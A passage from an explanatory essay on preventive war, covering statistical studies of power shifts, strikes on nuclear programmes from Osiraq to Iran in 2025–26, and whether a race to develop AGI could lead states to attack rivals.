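He defined security broadly, to include preventive and preemptive wars and any war to protect territory, independence or a regime. He counted Japan's attack in 1941 under security. He listed both security and standing as motives for the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more. Security became more important in the twentieth century, when it contributed to 10 of 31 wars.

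Lebow says the figure for security is low partly because the study covers only the states that started wars, and their victims were certainly worried about security. This is a good defence of theories about why states arm or fight back. It is a weaker defence of the theory of preventive war, in which the frightened state attacks.

Lebow's count of motives is less informative about windows of opportunity. A king who wants glory may attack this year because his neighbour is briefly weak, and the war will still count as a war for standing. Lebow writes that rising powers mostly attack great powers that are temporarily vulnerable. His count is therefore evidence that fear of decline is seldom the motive for war, but not that windows rarely affect when wars start.

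Lebow also found that dominant powers started 21 wars, none of them against a rising power. If fear of being overtaken regularly led states to start preventive wars, one would expect at least a few of the 21 to have been against rising powers. Lebow thinks great powers prefer to turn a rising power's ambitions towards weaker countries and then accept it as an equal.

But the result depends on narrow categories. The only years he counts as dominance come from France before 1815 and the United States since the First World War. He also stops counting a state as "rising" once the great powers accept it as one of them. He lists Russia as a great power from 1721, so Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914 could not count as fear of a rising power.

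He also compares how often different kinds of states start wars, and concludes that dominant and rising powers are the most aggressive. Dominant powers account for 9 per cent of the years that states spent in his categories, but started 24 of the 120 attacks, or 20 per cent. Rising powers account for 24 per cent of the years and the same share of attacks (29), so by his totals they were no more aggressive than average. Elsewhere in the article he attributes only 16 wars to them, which would make them less aggressive than average.

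### Studies that include peaceful cases

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler compared the strongest powers by national output from 1860 to 1975 and included periods that passed without war. They found no major wars in periods when neither power overtook the other, and wars in about half of the periods when one did. They argue that the danger comes from a rising state that dislikes the rules the leading state has made and becomes strong enough to challenge them.

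The finding that war followed half of all overtakings rests on a handful of wars, and it doesn't show that the rising state was responsible. Germany overtook Britain in output before 1914, so the First World War fits the theory that rising states start wars if one looks at those two countries. If one looks at Germany and Russia, it fits window theory, because Germany was the declining state. Counting overtakings also misses windows that open without one.

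*Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) tested the preventive motive itself, which Lemke wrote that no general statistical study had yet done. He defined a measurable version of the motive, looked at how often it was present when wars broke out, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. He did this for two types of pairs of states, one of which was pairs of major powers.

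The motive was often present when states went to war, but it had no consistent effect on whether they did. This would happen in the invented example if 800 of the 1,000 pairs had a window, because most wars would begin during a window but most pairs that stayed at peace would have one too. Inconsistent results don't rule out an effect, though, and a study that measures the motive badly will tend to find a weak effect even if the real one is strong.

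In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson pointed out that a test needs leaders' expectations of future power, and that observed power is a poor substitute. They built a statistical model of future power and used its estimates to measure these expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

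This is probably the best statistical evidence for the theory, because it uses a forecast and identifies which side attacks. The result would not have appeared if rising states had been the attackers. But the forecasts come from a model, and leaders may have expected something different. If Van Evera is right that governments often imagine windows, even a good model of real power will miss many of the cases in which they felt pressure to attack. A large proportional increase in risk can also leave war unlikely, as in the invented table, where 96 per cent of windows close peacefully.

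*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) combines a mathematical model with a historical test, using data from 1816 to 1992 on the major powers in Lemke's study. Its main results are that unlikely but extreme power shifts are the most dangerous, and that war becomes more likely when states pay higher interest on their debts.

The bargaining model suggests why debt could matter. In the earlier example, the rising state had to hand over 3.2 times the prize's yearly value in the first year, which was more than its share for that year. It might manage the payment if it could borrow against its future gains at a low enough interest rate.

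The study presents historical evidence for the effect of interest rates. Its claim about unlikely but extreme shifts comes from the mathematics and would be hard to check against the historical record, because most shifts of that kind that states fear never happen.

### Powers that slow down after a long rise

Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, argues that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years have been *peaking powers*, which he defines as rising powers whose economic booms have slowed but not yet stopped. Years of growth have given such a country the means to challenge other states, and the slowdown gives it a reason to do so while it tries to restart its rise.

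Beckley's mechanism resembles window theory, but the state fears economic slowdown rather than a loss of relative power. A country whose growth falls from 10 per cent a year to 5 is still gaining on a rival that grows at 2 per cent, so it has no window unless its leaders expect that trend to reverse. Beckley's mechanism can still apply, because the government may seize markets or resources to rescue its economy even if it isn't worried about the military balance.

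Beckley also studies a broader outcome than war. In an earlier paper on China, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, he wrote that past rising powers became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad when their economies slowed. A state can fit that description by expanding its navy or bullying a neighbour, so the evidence supports a warning about hostile behaviour better than a forecast of war.

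The definition also affects which countries count as slowing powers. Lebow lists Japan as a rising power from 1965 to 1990. Its boom then ended abruptly, and it attacked nobody. Japan may not fit the definition because its growth stopped rather than slowed, or its alliance with the United States may have made war pointless. But a researcher who finds a separate reason to exclude each peaceful case will be left mostly with aggressors. To show that a slowdown makes states more dangerous, a study has to compare slowing powers with similar ones that kept growing, and apply the same definition to states that stayed at peace.

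### Crude measures and disputed codings

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure power. Lindley used a common index that combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. These are reasonable measures of how long a country could fight, but poor measures of its position in a particular year. The index omits Japan's oil stocks in 1941 and Russia's railway timetable in 1914, although both were central to the decisions to go to war.

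Indexes of national power can differ greatly from what people believed at the time. Lebow and Benjamin Valentino built a simpler index by multiplying each country's economic output by its population. By that measure, Russia was the leading power from the early eighteenth century until 1895, and China overtook the United States in the 1980s. Contemporaries thought France was the leading power until 1815 and Britain after that. Researchers who relied on this index would look for frightened governments in the wrong countries and decades.

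Researchers also disagree about which state attacked first in some wars. The two databases that Lindley combined name different attackers in 22 of the 79 wars, because one records who made the first serious attack and the other records who made the first military move of any kind. Under a strict reading of the second rule, Poland was the attacker in the Second World War. In Lindley's study, the choice of rule only changed the number of clear cases from 15 to 17, but it could matter more in a study of whether the rising or the declining state attacked.

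Motives are even harder to code. After a century of study, historians still disagree about whether fear or ambition was the main motive for the German decision of 1914, but researchers building a data set must give the case a single label. Better indices would not fix this, because the disagreement is about what leaders wanted.

### The wars that careful states avoid

Even if researchers could measure every window perfectly, they might find few wars where the incentive to attack is strongest, because rising states also know about the danger. A rising state can keep quiet, make concessions or slow its build-up, and a declining state can get what it wants with a threat. For this reason, *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst 2010) covers reassurance and coercion as well as preventive action. In the Debs and Monteiro model, the threat of attack can stop a state from building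 the weapons that would have opened the window.

This selection effect can even make severe windows look safer than mild ones. In an invented example, 100 pairs of states have severe windows, and each declining state has a 20 per cent chance of attacking unless its rival gives way. If 90 of the rising states give way in time, the remaining ten pairs will produce about two wars. Another 100 pairs have mild windows and a 4 per cent chance of attack. If none of the rising states in this group makes concessions, it will produce about four wars.

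Some evidence suggests that states do behave this way. Lebow notes that rising powers mostly avoid antagonising great powers, whose approval they need to become great powers themselves. But *The Preemptive Paradox*, a doctoral dissertation, offers a simpler explanation for why great powers so seldom attack rising ones. It argues that a rising power usually poses little immediate threat, so established powers worry more about rivals that can already hurt them.

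Both explanations predict few preventive wars, so a count of wars can't distinguish them. Studying how rising states behave would help. If the dissertation is right, rising states that provoke a stronger neighbour should rarely be attacked, but if caution prevents war, they should be attacked much more often than cautious ones. In the invented example, severe windows lead to war only 2 per cent of the time, but a rising state that took this as proof of safety and refused all concessions would face a 20 per cent risk of war.

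## Attacks on nuclear programmes

A rival's nuclear programme is one of the clearest windows a government sees, because a first bomb suddenly lets even a weak state threaten terrible damage. Intelligence agencies can estimate roughly when the rival will have a bomb from how fast it is producing *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Aircraft can also destroy the few large plants that produce this material, whereas a rival's economic growth has no comparable targets.

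A state that fears a shift in power from another country's nuclear programme can attack the programme without fighting the whole country. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that other states have the opportunity and the incentive to use force in the years before a country finishes its first bomb. Their comparison across countries supports this, but it covers militarised conflict in general, and states seldom attack the nuclear facilities themselves.

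### How often states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Attacks and serious plans were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged and when the target was highly autocratic. In 2020, another team reproduced the estimate for previous fighting using the original data and code. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test the judgements about which plans were serious.

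In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–44, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. Such attacks are weak evidence for window theory, because the attacker was already at war.

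Peacetime attacks were much rarer. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two since 1941, both by Israel. They leave out an American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993, which could also be counted as part of the unfinished 1991 conflict. Fuhrmann describes about ten pairs of states in which one considered striking the other's programme but did not. For example, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. None of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons had its facilities bombed by another state before it succeeded.

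The 2010 study also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Some individual cases are hard to reconcile with this. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States spared China and North Korea partly because the military costs looked too high, and that Indian officials worried about condemnation if they bombed Pakistan. The discrepancy probably arises because most of the actual strikes happened in wartime, when the target was already fighting back.

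### Did bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981 work?

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), reports estimates of the reactor's output that differ by a factor of eight. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium:

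| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |

Reiter thinks Iraq could not have diverted enough plutonium for a bomb unnoticed. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also inspected it. Making that much plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying it.

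After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret bomb programme. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the treaty that bans most countries from building nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm the damage to the reactor while his teams enriched uranium elsewhere. In 1990, he estimated that the necessary centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994.

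Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the best defender of the raid, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had not yet solved several problems of weapon design, so it probably would not have had a bomb by then even without the raid.

Reiter has the better argument about the reactor. It is less certain that the raid caused the programme to grow so much. In December 1979 Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb, and Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, so he had other reasons to expand the programme. Iraq also deceived the inspectors throughout that decade, which suggests that they might have missed a secret plant even if Israel had never attacked. But the raid removed the part of the programme that foreigners could watch most easily.

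Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, later wrote that neither Iraq nor Syria fully resumed its programme after Israel attacked it. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this "at best deeply misleading" because it leaves out what Iraq did after 1981. Iraq's programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have planned on.

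### When is a delay worth having?

An attack can delay a bomb and still make it more likely that the target eventually builds one. Suppose a rival's bomb would harm a state by the same amount every year after it was built, and the state discounts later losses by a tenth a year, as in the bargaining example. If the state does nothing, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of building the bomb. A strike would raise that chance to 80 per cent but delay the bomb. Even if the strike itself did the state no harm, it would be worthwhile only if it delayed the bomb by more than about nine years.

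The result is very different if the rival is already determined. If a strike raises the chance from 80 per cent to certainty, a delay of just over two years is enough. An attacker therefore needs to know what the target intends as well as what it is building, and intentions are much harder to observe.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Belfer Center, 2011) suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that can already produce fissile material can recover faster, and its leaders have more invested in the programme, so an attack may speed it up.

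Syria fits the first half of this idea. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel's public silence made it easier for Syria to hold back. There is no good evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, and the terrorist group Islamic State later captured the surrounding area, so few people now regret the strike. Al Kibar is the strongest case for a limited strike, but Syria depended on one plant and one foreign supplier, and its civil war from 2011 would have made a nuclear programme hard to continue anyway.

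### The programme that did not exist

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's analysts disagreed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

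The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the sort of mistake that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts when a state cannot rule out a secret programme. But inspectors were in Iraq and reporting their findings, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the invasion. Iraq had hidden a large programme from inspectors before 1991, which gave American officials a reason to dismiss later findings that it had none.

Some of those officials also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Some of the people who chose war believed the window was real, while others found it a useful argument for war. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that the government had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the one reason everyone could agree on.

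### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread its programme over several sites, perhaps including secret ones. The first obstacle disappeared in 2024, when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly. By 2025 Israel had also crippled Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, and damaged Iran's air defences. Iran could expect to recover, so Israel faced a temporary opportunity as well as a growing danger.

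Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Iran fired missiles at Israel, and the fighting lasted 12 days in all.

According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, American agencies estimated before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, so the attack added roughly six months. But these estimates assume that Iran tries to build one, and Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged* reports that the same agencies believe Iran stopped its organised weapons programme in 2003.

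The delay was small partly because Iran may still have its uranium. Before the attack it had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that a bomb normally needs. The IAEA thinks this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since the attack, they have been unable to check where the uranium is.

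Inspectors also did not get to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces concentrated on the country's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry. After two months of war, the American estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. A truce followed in April. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), required Iran at least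 to dilute its enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

Fighting resumed that summer. American analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. By November inspectors had still seen none of the bombed sites, and their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to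 let inspections resume* (2026).

As of 4 December 2026, the war had not been settled. Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. President Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

It is too early to say whether the attacks made an Iranian bomb more or less likely. Eighteen months have passed since June 2025, longer than Iran supposedly needed to build a bomb, and there is no public evidence that it has built one. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the head of the IAEA said in October 2026 that nothing indicated Iran was repairing the bombed plants. The attacks may have frightened Iran's leaders, or the leaders may never have decided to build a bomb. They may also be working on one in secret. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*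 (2026) describes alarm about a site at Pickaxe Mountain that Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb.

Earlier sabotage gives some support to the fear that attacks speed up a programme. AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* shows that Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent on 16 April 2021, five days after an attack, probably by Israel, on its Natanz plant. But talks with the United States had just begun, so Iran may also have been trying to improve its bargaining position.

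### Programmes that states left alone

The attacked programmes differed from those that other states considered attacking in what the target could do in return:

| Target (possible attacker) | Shift feared | Intelligence | Ability to retaliate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacked** | | | | |
| Iraq, 1981 (Israel) | A hostile state's first bomb | Site known, output disputed | Low, while fighting Iran | Reactor destroyed, secret programme grew |
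| Syria, 2007 (Israel) | A hostile neighbour's first bomb | Good on the reactor, thin on weapons work | Some missiles, unused | Reactor destroyed, no known rebuilding |
| Iraq, 2003 (US) | A bomb within the decade | Wrong | Low, apart from feared chemical weapons | Government overthrown, no programme found |
| Iran, 2025 (Israel, US) | A bomb within months of a decision | Good on the main plants | Missiles and threats to shipping | Plants wrecked, uranium missing, a second war |
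| **Not attacked** | | | | |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 (US) | End of the American monopoly | Poor | Could overrun much of Western Europe | Test in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 (US) | A fifth nuclear power | Partial | Large army near American allies | Test in 1964 |
| China, 1969 (Soviet Union) | Growth of a small arsenal | Fairly good, after years of Soviet aid | Large army and a few bombs | Border talks |
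| Pakistan, 1982–87 (India) | Loss of India's nuclear lead | Main plant known | Could bomb Indian reactors | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1994 (US) | A hostile state's first bomb | Reactor known, plutonium stock uncertain | Artillery in range of Seoul | Freeze, then a test in 2006 |

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using small nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. In 1963 they sounded out Moscow about joint action, but the Soviets were not interested. Other American analysts argued that the United States was so strong that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance between them. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

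The Soviet Union had a more urgent quarrel with China. After deadly border clashes in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Americans disapproved, and China agreed to border talks that autumn. Moscow may have used its remaining advantage only to threaten China, without ever intending to attack.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant and then called it off. Pakistani officials had considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984, so both countries' facilities were at risk. In December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January. The agreement required little trust, because each country could retaliate if the other broke it.

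During the 1994 North Korean crisis, William Perry, the American defence secretary, was prepared to risk war. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that if the United States attacked, North Korea would "be coming south". The United States and North Korea instead made a deal that froze the North's plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium during the freeze and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, the deal delayed its plutonium programme for much longer than the June 2025 attack is thought to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

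### When a strike stays limited

A limited strike is meant to remove one capability and leaves the rival government and the dispute in place, whereas a preventive war is meant to defeat the rival or force a settlement. The motive can be the same for both, and the attacker cannot decide alone which one it will get. The raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were over within hours because neither country retaliated.

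A strike is also more likely to stay limited if it doesn't need repeating. Israel could stop after destroying a single reactor in Iraq or Syria, but in Iran the uranium and the expertise survived. An attacker in that position has to keep bombing, accept the risk that the state will build a bomb, or target the government that might order one. By February 2026 the United States and Israel had moved well beyond a limited strike.

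These cases suggest that states act on windows when the target is weak and they expect to lose little by attacking. All four targets were far weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict over new nuclear capabilities, similarly argues that such conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is large. Levy's point that a very strong state can safely wait applies less well when its rival is close to getting a nuclear weapon.

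However, weakness alone is not enough to prompt an attack. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. President George W. Bush wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed Syria's reactor with "no sweat", but he refused Israel's request to do it because he expected "severe blowback". Israel also took part in three of the four attacks, so the pattern may partly reflect Israel's unusual fear of its neighbours.

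Leaders can also badly underestimate what a war will cost. In late 2002 the White House budget director estimated that a war with Iraq would cost $50–60 billion, but it eventually cost more than ten times that. Nine months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war, and ships were still being attacked in the Gulf.

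## Would advanced AI create the conditions for preventive attack?

Many AI experts predict that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, will gain enormous military and economic advantages. A country that believes this has a reason to attack a rival that is about to develop AGI. If the country develops AGI first, it has a reason to attack any rival that is catching up.

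Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider both possibilities in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, an American research institute. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask how this would affect the risk of war. They use four variables, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a future in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

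The list resembles Levy's four expectations, but Levy asked whether a declining state could win a war. Burdette and Demelash ask whether force would be a cost-effective way to stop the decline. Their question suits a technology programme better, because an attacker might stop the programme without defeating the country that owns it.

The paper works through three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that states are more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Leaders would be most tempted to attack if they expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the comparison to "preventive attacks", which can include a raid that never becomes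 a war.

This result fits part of the nuclear record, since the states that attacked nuclear programmes were much stronger than their targets. But the United States did not fight to keep its atomic monopoly in 1945–49, so the prospect of losing a monopoly does not always lead a state to attack. The result is also a judgement about which danger is greater, based on scenarios rather than measurements.

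### How large would the shift be?

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's 1995 theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only country to develop it would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way in everything and keep doing so. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

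Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking a promise, so they would have little reason to trust its promises today. Delaney therefore sees a significant risk of what he calls pre-emptive war, though by the definitions used here it would be preventive. He thinks other countries would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war if the rival could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone.

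Fearon himself expects a much smaller shift. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack. To escape that vulnerability, a country would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, which RAND produced with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

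Such a strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The target could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If its rival built a good missile defence, the target could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

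Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even if AGI made a country many times richer, that country could not safely take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He concludes that the chance of a decisive military advantage is too small to justify attacking first.

This argument is persuasive about invasion but less reassuring about what governments will fear. If nobody can test a disarming strike, a country that fears one cannot test whether its weapons would survive it. Fearon admits he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. One reader of Delaney's post, who had investigated the question for a while, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent. These are all informed guesses, because the technology does not exist yet.

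The size of the lead may matter as much as the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that very advanced AI could be decisive against countries with today's AI but not against countries only slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as new technology did in the Industrial Revolution, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that is close behind therefore has less to fear, even if the leader reaches AGI.

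### How fast would it come?

Germany had about three years' notice of the shift in power from Russia's railways and new regiments, but a shift caused by advanced AI might come with much less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a possible *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. They think the crucial role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering may be an early stage of this.

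In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Since then, forecasts have quickly moved to earlier dates. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

An army can't change as fast as software. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for drone swarms would still need factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Clark observes that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, countries that are behind may feel they have time to catch up.

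The pace matters for the same reason as in the earlier bargaining model. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning a war now (*p* = 0.5) and fears that this will fall by 40 percentage points, with *c* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 as before. Its rival could concede enough to prevent an attack if the fall happened in eight equal yearly steps, but not if it happened all at once. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure such odds for AI.

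If AI software improves faster than armies can change, a government might see strong evidence that it was about to decline long before its military position changed. It would have time to negotiate, but also time to attack while its chances were still good.

### Would leaders believe the forecast?

In 1914, German generals could read about Russia's plans in the newspapers, but a leader worried about AI has to act on a disputed forecast. The loss that leader expects therefore depends on how likely a shift in power seems.

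With the numbers above, the formula predicts war when the expected fall in the country's chance of winning exceeds 0.067. The feared fall is 0.4, so the country attacks if it thinks that fall has more than about a one in six chance of happening. War now is worth 4 to the country. Peace is worth 4.6 if the shift never comes, but only 1 if it does, because the rival then concedes everything for one year and nothing afterwards.

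Patell and Guest (2026) use a different model in *Demonstrating Restraint* but reach a similar rule. A state holds back only if the probability that its rival will exploit a decisive advantage is no higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. In the example, compared with a peace in which the shift never comes, the state loses 0.6 from war and 3.6 from the shift, so the threshold is again one in six.

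A rival of the United States might doubt three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose the rival's government gives each of these a 55 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. It then sees about a 17 per cent chance that all three are true. If it lowers the last figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 9 per cent and it has no reason to attack.

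Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI affect how people want to respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This resembles Van Evera's expectation that the officials who see the largest window will argue hardest for drastic action. It also fits his argument that windows lead to hurried decisions, though participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of their recommendations.

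Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But they also quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such statements show that some American officials take the benefits of winning seriously. They are weaker evidence that anyone would fight over AI, because a country that expects to win a race has little reason to stop it by force.

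China is more likely to fear losing, but Rendall and colleagues write that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If its leaders thought they would lose their independence by coming second, they would probably be racing already.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about how large and how near the danger is might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. American agencies have misjudged hidden nuclear programmes in both directions, underestimating the Soviet one in 1949 and overestimating Iraq's in 2002.

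### What would the stronger country do with its lead?

A large shift in power is much less frightening if the rising state is unlikely to exploit it. In 1952–54 the United States expected to lose its nuclear superiority but not its sovereignty, and it did not attack. Japan did attack in 1941, when Tojo feared that it would become a third-class nation.

The worst fears about AI are closer to Tojo's. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" if the United States uses a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. They think a government that expected this might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

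A country's good behaviour today would do little to reassure a government that fears its lead in AI. The country may respect its neighbours now because they could hurt it, and an overwhelming advantage would remove that reason. Its leaders may also be replaced, or having so much power may change them. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has ever held so much power, so rivals may assume the worst.

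Companies, rather than the government, currently lead the American effort to build AGI. This might make the technology look less threatening, but foreign governments may not see much difference between a company's project and a government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

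Fearon's argument weakens the fear of being coerced by a stronger rival, because a country that can still destroy that rival's cities can resist demands on its vital interests, though it could still lose many smaller disputes. Expecting coercion would therefore be most dangerous if leaders also believed that AI would take away their ability to retaliate.

### Could force stop the programme?

Israel could end the immediate danger from Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 by destroying one building each time. In Iran, the nuclear expertise survived the bombing, and the uranium may have too.

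Some parts of an AI programme are easy to attack. Training the most advanced systems takes large data centres and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. At least one analyst has written that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China is about to reach AGI first.

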